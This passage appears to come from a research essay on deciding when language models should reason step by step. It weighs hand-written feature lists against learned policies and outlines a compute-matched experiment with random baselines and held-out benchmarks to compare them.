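Psychology might still contribute through a written list of features that call for thinking, such as the number of hops, a demand for proof, rival strategies and the number of variables to relate at once. Jia and colleagues give a formula that covers both a written list and a learned policy:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

Each g is a feature of the question or of the model's own state, each w is its weight, and the model starts to think when the score crosses a threshold. People choose the features and perhaps the weights when they write a list, while a learned policy picks up both from results. Anthropic's suggested instruction is a written list with one item, multistep reasoning, and OpenAI's advice to developers on effort levels is a longer list.

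A list is easy to read and to correct, needs no training data, and might work on kinds of questions that a learned policy wasn't trained on. But whether a question needs thinking depends on the model. The number of hops models can make without writing anything down has grown quickly, so a list that suited one model would soon cause too much thinking in its successor. A list of these four features would also miss obscure single facts, which reasoning helps some models recall. A learned policy can in principle adapt to its own model's knowledge.

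Learned policies have trouble with unfamiliar questions, however. Wang and colleagues trained a predictor of difficulty on a language model's internal activity. It worked less well on kinds of question outside its training data, and ten times as much data didn't help it rank new questions of the kinds it was trained on. They suspect that a question's text reveals only so much about how hard it is. If they are right, a written list faces the same limit, because it draws on the same text. It would then be better to start reasoning and stop early if it proves unnecessary.

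To compare the two, researchers could take a single model and answer several thousand questions many times each, with and without thinking. This would give the success rates p₀ and p₁ for every question and the extra tokens that thinking used, and so the true gain from thinking. Independent raters, who had not seen the results, would score each question on the four features. The researchers could then compare these ways of choosing when to think:

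- the written list with equal weights;
- the written list with weights fitted to the results;
- a learned policy;
- a learned policy that also receives the four scores;
- choosing at random.

All five methods should use the same number of tokens overall, since a policy that thinks more will usually look more accurate. Random choice is an essential baseline because many commercial routers did worse. The researchers should keep some benchmarks out of the training data entirely and check whether each method can tell hard questions from easy ones *within* a benchmark, so that a policy can't succeed by recognizing which benchmark a question came from.

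A second set of questions would vary each feature separately while keeping the length of the text constant. The same facts could form a chain of one, two or four hops, or support a question about either what is likely or what must follow. This would show which features matter on their own and provide the missing test of relational complexity in language models.

Comparing a list with a learned policy would require a large sample, because the two may well differ in accuracy by less than two points on familiar material, where the learned policy should do better. With 800 questions, Wang and colleagues could measure most differences in accuracy only to within about two points either way, and halving that margin takes four times as many questions.

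The comparison on unfamiliar benchmarks would be more informative. If the list still worked there while the learned policy dropped to chance, that would justify including psychologists' features in the design. If adding the four scores to the learned policy made no difference even there, either the policy would already be using the information in them or they would contain nothing useful to that model.
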